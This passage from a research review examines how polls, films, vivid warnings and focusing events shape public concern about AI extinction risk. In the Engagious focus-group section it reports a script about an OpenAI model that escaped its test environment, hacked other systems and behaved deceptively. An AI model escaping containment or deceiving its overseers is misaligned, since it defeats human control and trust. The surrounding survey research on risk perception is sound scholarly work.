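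Naming a cause also seems to make people more concerned. Early in YouGov's 2023 poll, 43 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Later in the same poll, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, though that is only one possible cause. YouGov compares this to breaking the conjunction rule, although that rule applies to probabilities, so the mistake isn't strictly the same. A poll that asks only about AI will probably find more concern than people felt before the pollster mentioned it.

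Smaller changes made less difference. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 Americans about AI after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and 46 per cent were concerned. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction first, before any such wording could prime people to worry. It also listed AI with eight other threats and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46 per cent.

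### Are people more worried about AI than they think it likely?

In YouGov's 2023 list of nine threats, AI came seventh for likelihood but fifth for concern. More Americans thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity than thought AI was, yet 46 per cent were concerned about AI and 37 per cent about asteroids. Both questions were about extinction, so respondents can't have thought one outcome was worse than the other. They may have worried more about AI because people are building it and could decide to stop.

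The neglect hypothesis predicts that AI will trail nuclear weapons by at least as much on concern as on likelihood. In this poll, AI trailed by 20 points on concern and 26 points on likelihood. The six-point difference is small for a poll of 1,000 people, but its direction is opposite to the one predicted.

Rethink Priorities objects that "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone who ticks it may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. To measure anxiety alone, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Seventy-two per cent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Rethink Priorities did not ask the same question about nuclear war or pandemics, which people may also seldom think about.

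Those who did worry about AI were mostly people who expected it to do more harm than good overall. Their worry was less closely related to whether they expected it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that this may be because people can imagine losing a job more easily than the end of humanity. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that a question about overall harm covers everything that could worry anyone about AI, including extinction.

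In the YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if harmless experience of chatbots crowded out frightening images, as it does in the invented example of Anna and Ben. But age might explain the difference, because 60 per cent of people under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over, and young people may use AI more. The poll therefore can't show how using a chatbot affects people's fears.

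### Concern in 2026

Polls from 2023 are out of date because American concern about AI has grown since then. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In news reports that month, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, and the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a similar figure.

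YouGov's 46 per cent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent three years later are not directly comparable. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with. Quinnipiac also polled just after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that any technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 84 per cent who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy.

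YouGov's own figures make a better comparison over time. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had access to the same films and chatbots, so imagery alone is unlikely to explain why only liberals became more concerned. Politicians and partisan news outlets may have had more influence.

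*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five American surveys of general attitudes to AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found 52 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In October, Ipsos found that 17 per cent thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good. The wording made some difference, because many people choose a middle option when they have one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

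Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. An opt-in poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent when it asked a random sample the same question. YouGov and Rethink Priorities both used opt-in panels, though they weighted the answers to match the population. Their figures for young people and for unlikely threats such as aliens therefore deserve particular caution. Careless answers are less likely to explain why nuclear war ranks well above AI in poll after poll.

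This recent concern does not show that the public now ranks AI above the other threats. The surveys Roser compared did not ask about nuclear war or pandemics, and concern about those may have risen too. *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (Yeni Şafak, November 2025) reported a YouGov poll in which 46 per cent of Americans thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years. American attitudes also do not represent the world's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

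### Likely, but not a priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June for *NEW POLL* (2026). Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

By those figures, only about 2 per cent of voters both thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity and named it as a top issue. That is about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. Among other voters, 5 or 6 per cent named AI, so those who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely to name it. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI must have had a concern other than extinction, such as jobs.

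The gap could exist even if voters meant their answers. They could choose only two issues, so AI had to compete with problems such as the cost of living, just as it competes with nuclear war for a place among the likeliest causes of extinction. They may also have meant that extinction was likely in some distant century, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. But someone who sincerely expected AI to kill everyone within a few decades would have few issues to rank above it. More probably, many of the 27 per cent ticked "likely" without having thought about the matter before or expecting to think about it again.

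Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

AI ranks low as a public concern in Europe as well as in the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also say that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. They want to mobilise the public and, after testing several messages, recommend talking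 about jobs and children instead of extinction.

In a YouGov survey, a quarter of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction, close to the 27 per cent of voters who said so of AI. If salience depended on how likely people think extinction is, the two issues should rank about equally, but Seismic found climate change well established as a public problem and AI far down the list. Americans also expect climate change to do harm they can picture, and 56 per cent think it likely that rising seas will submerge cities. This fits the neglect hypothesis better than the rankings by likelihood do. But decades of campaigning and support from political parties could also have raised the salience of climate change, whether or not people can picture the harm.

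People support precautions against remote dangers when asked, even if those dangers are not among their top issues. In 2016 only 2 per cent of British people thought humanity would die out within 100 years, yet YouGov found that about three-quarters wanted the government to plan for nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. More than half wanted plans for a meteor strike. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. But a government that follows voters' top issues would hear little about these dangers.

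### What do people mean when they call AI a risk?

People who fear that AI threatens human survival may not be imagining a machine revolt. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Films about AI usually feature hostile machines, so under the overrating hypothesis, we would expect the opposite order.

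Some people also worry about catastrophic risks in general. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes research by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, who found that about one in three Americans think the world will end in their lifetime. Those people tend to see climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe than others do. In YouGov's 2023 poll, one American in ten was concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction, including aliens. A high rating for AI from someone like this reflects their general outlook more than anything specific to AI.

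People who see more risk in AI may even want their armed forces to use it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in January 2026 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated four statements about AI's risks, on unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

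After allowing for other attitudes, such as how beneficial people thought AI was and how willing they were to use military force, people who saw more risk supported military AI slightly more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, so someone at the top of the scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. The same difference in perceived benefits would add 2.7 points. The link between risk and support held even for the system that kills without human intervention, the least popular use in every country.

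Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, assume that other countries are already arming themselves with it, and so think an army without it would be defenceless. Other respondents may agree that AI is risky because they think it will matter a great deal, for good and for ill. A third possibility is that some people give high ratings to almost anything in a survey. That would also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI too, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

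The survey measured opinion only once, so it can't separate these explanations. It also grouped existential threats with unemployment and voter manipulation, so it doesn't show how people who specifically fear extinction feel about military AI. If the arms-race explanation is right, though, more fear of AI could increase public demand for the kind of AI people say they fear.

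## Do science fiction and vivid warnings make people overrate AI risk or dismiss it?

There is little experimental evidence that films make people worry too much about AI, as sceptics often claim, or that they make a real danger look silly, as some people who worry about AI claim. Written and spoken warnings do raise people's estimates of the danger, at least for the next hour or so, but usually not by much. It is less clear that warnings make people rank AI higher among their priorities.

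### The two complaints about films

After a run of public warnings about AI in 2023, the cryptographer Matthew Green described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Drezner replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that we should expect people to think of films, because history has few examples of a world nearly ending, and even fewer caused by a new technology. Experts and citizens looking for an example therefore find fictional ones as easily as real ones. Drezner adds that, according to some research, people process fiction and non-fiction in much the same way.

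Opponents of AI regulation can use Drezner's reasoning to argue that the fear of AI is mistaken, though Drezner doesn't argue this. They can say that if decades of films about murderous computers have prejudiced the public, lawmakers should discount public alarm before they pass a moratorium that may be hard to lift. Yudkowsky, who takes the danger very seriously, also objects to treating films as evidence of whether machines would revolt, because screenwriters choose events that make a good story.

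Trippenbach and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They accept that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI, but think the films' heroes and killer robots lead audiences to group that risk with superhero villains. They did not test this. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried instead that popular stories polarise opinion and distract people from what the technology can currently do.

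Science fiction and vivid warnings could make some people overrate AI risk and others dismiss it, as in the example of Anna, who took the robot films seriously, and Ben, who found them silly.

### What people imagine and what they expect

A person can imagine a robot uprising in detail without expecting one. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students were asked to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and were asked separately what they expected to happen.

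The students usually found the bad future easier to describe, and many of them took it from films. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, and about a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario, as in "Like the Matrix!" One student had never seen *Terminator* but felt influenced by it anyway. The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that washed the dishes.

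But few students expected the futures they had so easily described. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it greatly exaggerated some truth. They tended to place the disasters 100 to 200 years away and thought the mildly pleasant futures were more achievable.

These answers are some evidence against the idea that vivid stories make people overrate AI risk. The students had the most detailed stories about futures they thought unlikely. Perhaps they knew the stories came from films and discounted them, as Pachur suggested people do with murders on the news.

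The interviews give only slight support to the idea that films make people dismiss the danger. A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative, and Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns that resemble a film plot. But a student who puts a machine takeover 150 years away might have thought the same without seeing any films. Testing the idea would require an experiment that gives people the same warning with and without a reminder of *Terminator* and compares how seriously they take it.

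Using real AI also changed how students thought about the films. In the later interviews they relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience with chatbots. Some said this experience showed how exaggerated the films were. Others thought that if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might not be so far-fetched.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. They gave people a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered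 this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

The reminder of the films made no significant difference to the sample as a whole. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't either, as Carpenter had found in earlier research. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was stronger if they had answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

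People who distrust machines may enjoy films about them, so the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons doesn't show that films cause the opposition. The stronger link after a reminder is better evidence, because the researchers randomized the order of the questions. It suggests that films affect what committed fans say, at least when the fans have just been thinking about films.

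The results for everyone else don't rule out an effect of films. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. More seriously, almost every American has picked up the idea of a machine revolt, as the Hungarian student did from *Terminator* without seeing it. If films have made the whole country more fearful, comparing people who have watched many with people who have watched few won't show it. Carpenter and Young also asked whether people opposed a type of weapon, not how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

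Some films may make people more comfortable with robots. Appel and co-authors showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterward, and people with a clearer understanding also associated such robots more strongly with themselves. A film can therefore make an unfamiliar technology seem less strange, which should lower its score for unknown risk.

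### What *The Day After* changed

The best-studied example of how fiction about a catastrophe affects public opinion is *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The American network ABC broadcast it in November 1983 to an audience of over 80 million, according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race.

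Crossen and colleagues ran national random telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it aired. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and no new campaign against nuclear weapons followed. Its one surprising effect was to help President Reagan, apparently because some viewers rallied behind the country's leader.

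Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and asked less about government policy and more about people's own thoughts and feelings. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

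The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger, and feel worse about it, without changing their opinion of what the government should do. Schofield and Pavelchak reported a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war and a change in how probable people thought it was, but their main conclusions were about people's mood.

Many of the effects in their survey also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy around it had reached everyone. People may instead have been reacting to the news. The United States began delivering new nuclear missiles to West Germany within days of the broadcast, which could have worried people whether or not they had heard of the film.

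The film also can't have caused the nuclear fears of the early 1980s. In a master's thesis on the period, Powell notes that people's sense that nuclear war was imminent, as measured in surveys, peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared. Those fears may have helped create an audience for the film.

William Adams, one of the researchers on the 1986 study, got similar results for another ABC production, the 1987 series *Amerika*, which depicted the United States under Soviet occupation. EPPC (1987) reports that 45 per cent of Adams's sample thought military spending was too high before the series, and 42 per cent of those who watched it thought so afterwards. The share who thought spending was about right rose from 39 to 42 per cent. Viewers may have taken the series as a warning about Soviet power, but it did not make them want higher military spending.

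*The Day After* may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan than through its effect on the rest of its audience. He saw it at Camp David before the broadcast, and Craig (2023) lists it among the events that led to a reversal in his rhetoric and policy. But his diary entry, as quoted by Mental Floss, only partly supports this. Reagan found the film "very effective" and was "greatly depressed" by it, but concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. An opponent of nuclear weapons could have watched the same scenes and concluded that the country should give up its deterrent.

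Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a success that films about AI would struggle to repeat. They argue that nuclear war was concrete to people in 1983 because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a plausible reason to expect less from a film about AI, but *The Day After* had only limited success. Although people reported stronger intentions to act, Crossen and colleagues found no new movement.

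### New films and scenarios about AI

In March 2026, Focus Features released *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell about a father-to-be trying to understand AI. The technology critic Tristan Harris hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* objects that the film absorbs the panic about AI instead of investigating it. Both views assume that the film influences its viewers, but no published study appears to have tested this.

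There is just as little evidence on written scenarios. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), tells a month-by-month story of AI systems that improve themselves ever faster. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that many readers find it unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, but they did not test readers' reactions.

In a small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of the 42 participants read about an imaginary national crisis caused by AI. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. Reading about the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but the sample was too small to be conclusive, and the participants came from a channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

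### Do headlines about extinction change minds?

Researchers know more about the effects of plain warnings. Organisations that warn about AI used to focus on persuading experts and officials, but some now pay popular video makers to reach the general public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. View counts don't measure whether viewers believed the warnings.

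People who study the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions, often fear that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that tested this. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would not vary.

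The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. "Unclear" marks results that could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
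| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (unclear) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (unclear) |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The headlines raised people's ratings of what AI could do to humanity, but only slightly. A rise of 0.25 or 0.28 is six or seven per cent of the length of a five-point scale, and the rise on the ten-point scale is about three per cent of its length. The capability question was also ambiguous, as Hoes and Gilardi recognised after the first experiment. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and someone can agree that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it will.

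The experiments give little support to the fear that reading about extinction makes people take AI's present harms less seriously. Only the second experiment found a sign of this, and the third, which was larger, did not. In comments published with the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate about the two kinds of risk need not be "either-or".

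Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, since a threat to humanity's existence should matter more than job losses or misinformation. Psychic numbing may be part of the reason, or people may have used the top of the scale for anything they thought was very bad.

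A longer text can change some opinions more clearly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they trusted safety testing less. The Bayes factors in favour of these changes were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. It was unclear whether the readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

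Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the change could come from taking a second survey. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed between the two surveys. If the later questions made pessimistic answers about testing more likely, the text's effect would look larger than it was. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because people answered the same question both times.

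The other 718 people in the study read neutral articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and others avoided them. The human terms made little or no difference to people's views. Readers seem to respond more to what a text claims about AI than to whether it makes AI sound like a person. However, a few verbs are a much weaker stimulus than an actor playing a robot.

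### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and after that the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 of the roughly 180 people there thought before and after the event.

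The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People chose from seven ranges, and 61 per cent chose the same one both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was. The researchers used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only stay the same or jump to another midpoint, and it jumped from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the next one up.

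People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
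| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably moved furthest because they had more to learn from the talk. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have appreciated the counterarguments better, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values more easily.

The audience was far from typical, as people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People answering the Harvard question also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers were not forecasts. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard the speaker argue for them. The event is good evidence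 that an interested audience will move towards a speaker's view, but weak evidence about the general public.

The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war also rose, from 93 per cent before the event to 96 per cent afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But nobody had to say what should get less money or attention as a result, so the question is a weaker test of priority than asking voters for their top two issues.

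Two smaller tests also found that warnings work, at least for a while. *Paper Summary*, an account of research on the American and Dutch public, reports that media items raised awareness of the risk of extinction from AI but did not raise support for military involvement in AI development. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot with 100 people in which short explanations raised concern and support for regulation. Its author wants to build a mass movement for AI safety and so had reason to hope for that result.

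### Which warnings do people find compelling?

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they tend to choose those about familiar harms. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling much more often than as the least.

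Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate harms mobilise people better than abstract ones.

Some of their findings fit this conclusion less well. One of the worst-performing messages described a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, which is more vivid and personal than a statement about inequality. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the threat to political action, so people can find a message compelling without acting on it.

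The method also can't show how much a message changes anyone's mind. Suppose 10 per cent of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 30 per cent would sign after one about extinction and 35 per cent after one about jobs. Most people might find the jobs message more compelling and rank the extinction message last, even though it tripled the number of signatures. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have had to show each person only one message and compare their later views or actions with those of people who saw none.

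The researchers are also advocates who want to mobilise the public. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail, but the result does support the strategy they recommend. They explain the result partly by saying that people avoid reminders of death, an idea from terror management theory. Psychologists have had trouble replicating some of that theory's main findings. The result also fits several simpler explanations, including that people don't believe extinction is likely.

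Internet search data are consistent with the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite well-publicised expert warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People apparently looked for solutions after hearing about particular victims, though the searches reveal little about which solutions they wanted.

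### Making the danger feel close

People may ignore extinction because it seems far off, but telling them that advanced AI is near doesn't necessarily alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, gave Americans different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten their jobs. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was distant.

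People may need to imagine how a danger would affect their own lives. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about this. A participant describes their circumstances, and the system writes the opening of a disaster story that fits them, then suggests continuations as they write. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

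Writing their own story made both risks feel closer to participants than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But it raised support for science funding by only 0.16 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story did, compared with 0.54 for satellite security. The difference in support for science funding between writing a story and unrelated writing was only 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

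Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also changed how they measured policy views between the experiments, which may explain some of the difference. In both experiments, effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the issue, as they had been at Harvard. If AI resembles science funding, a story that relates the danger to people's own lives may leave their politics almost unchanged. American opinion on AI had already begun to divide along party lines by 2026, which makes that more likely.

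A real incident may persuade people who doubt expert warnings. In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI as they listened. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

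In the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They told participants that an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had seemed speculative to them in the first round now seemed plausible.

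Participants in the second round also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. They still found the second message more persuasive than the first, which suggests that thinking of films doesn't always make the danger easier to dismiss. Perhaps a resemblance to science fiction reassures people only while nothing similar has happened. But the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident alone may not have brought the films to mind.

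The incident may not explain all of the change, because focus groups are usually small and the second round had different participants, who heard a rewritten script. Engagious also reports that first-round participants supported six proposed policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

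## How do vivid events and images change what governments put first?

Governments often act quickly after a disaster that voters have seen on the news, even when their own experts think other dangers are worse. The effect lasted for decades after residents of Love Canal in New York State found chemical waste near their homes, but it faded within a few years after COVID-19. Governments can also act without a vivid event. California has passed a law to prevent AI catastrophes of a kind that has never happened.

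### From an event to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. In 1996 TWA flight 800 crashed, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb or missile spread at once, though investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank explosion. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) describes the government's response. A new White House commission proposed extra safeguards against terrorism 45 days after its creation. Within a month of that report, President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. There are signs that officials never believed a bomb was responsible but thought it would look callous to say so.

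Politicians have good reason to respond like this, because voters can see a disaster that has happened but not one that was prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

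Accounts of an event pass through many people before they lead to a law, and each person can change them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) lists scientists, reporters, campaigners, public agencies and friends among those who strengthen or weaken a warning. It gives smoking and indoor radon, a radioactive gas, as examples of serious hazards that aroused little public interest. Officials can also respond to public concern before they have finished studying a danger. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because people were worried about them, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical.

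### Availability cascades

In an availability cascade, talk of a danger makes it seem more likely, which leads to more talk. Kuran and Sunstein divide the process into an informational part, in which people believe a claim because others seem to, and a reputational part, in which people repeat a claim to win approval or avoid blame.

A simplified example shows how the informational part can mislead sensible people. Suppose a waste site is safe, but residents start with no opinion. Each looks into it alone, has a two in three chance of reaching the right answer, and then announces a view at a meeting. The chance that the first two speakers both wrongly call the site dangerous is one in nine (1/3 × 1/3). If they do, the third will also call it dangerous, even after concluding alone that it is safe, because two neighbours' findings outweigh one. Everyone who speaks later is in the same position,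 so a hundred residents could agree that the site is dangerous because the first two were wrong. They are more likely to agree on the truth, since the chance that the first two are both right is four in nine. Either way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only two people's findings.

Concern for reputation can silence people who would have corrected the mistake. Someone who still thinks the site is safe may keep quiet for fear of seeming indifferent to sick children. Newcomers then hear only from people who are alarmed, and each new story gives them another example to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who deliberately start this process "availability entrepreneurs". They accept that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems.

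Public alarm can spread without a cascade, as when millions of people watch the same disaster and each decides independently that it could happen again. Kuran and Sunstein chose their examples to illustrate the theory, so the examples can't show how common cascades are. The theory assumes that repeated talk changes what people believe, yet Pachur's reanalysis found that estimates of common causes of death hardly followed the news. Cascades may work mainly on newer dangers that people can't check against their own experience, or by making people worried enough to demand action.

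### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls. It covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. The city soon had a school and playground on the site and houses beside it. After several wet years the canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press began reporting residents' fears about black sludge and burnt children.

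Lois Gibbs, a local resident, read these stories in June 1978 and went door to door organising protests. That August the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and tried to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. President Carter declared an emergency within days, and the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

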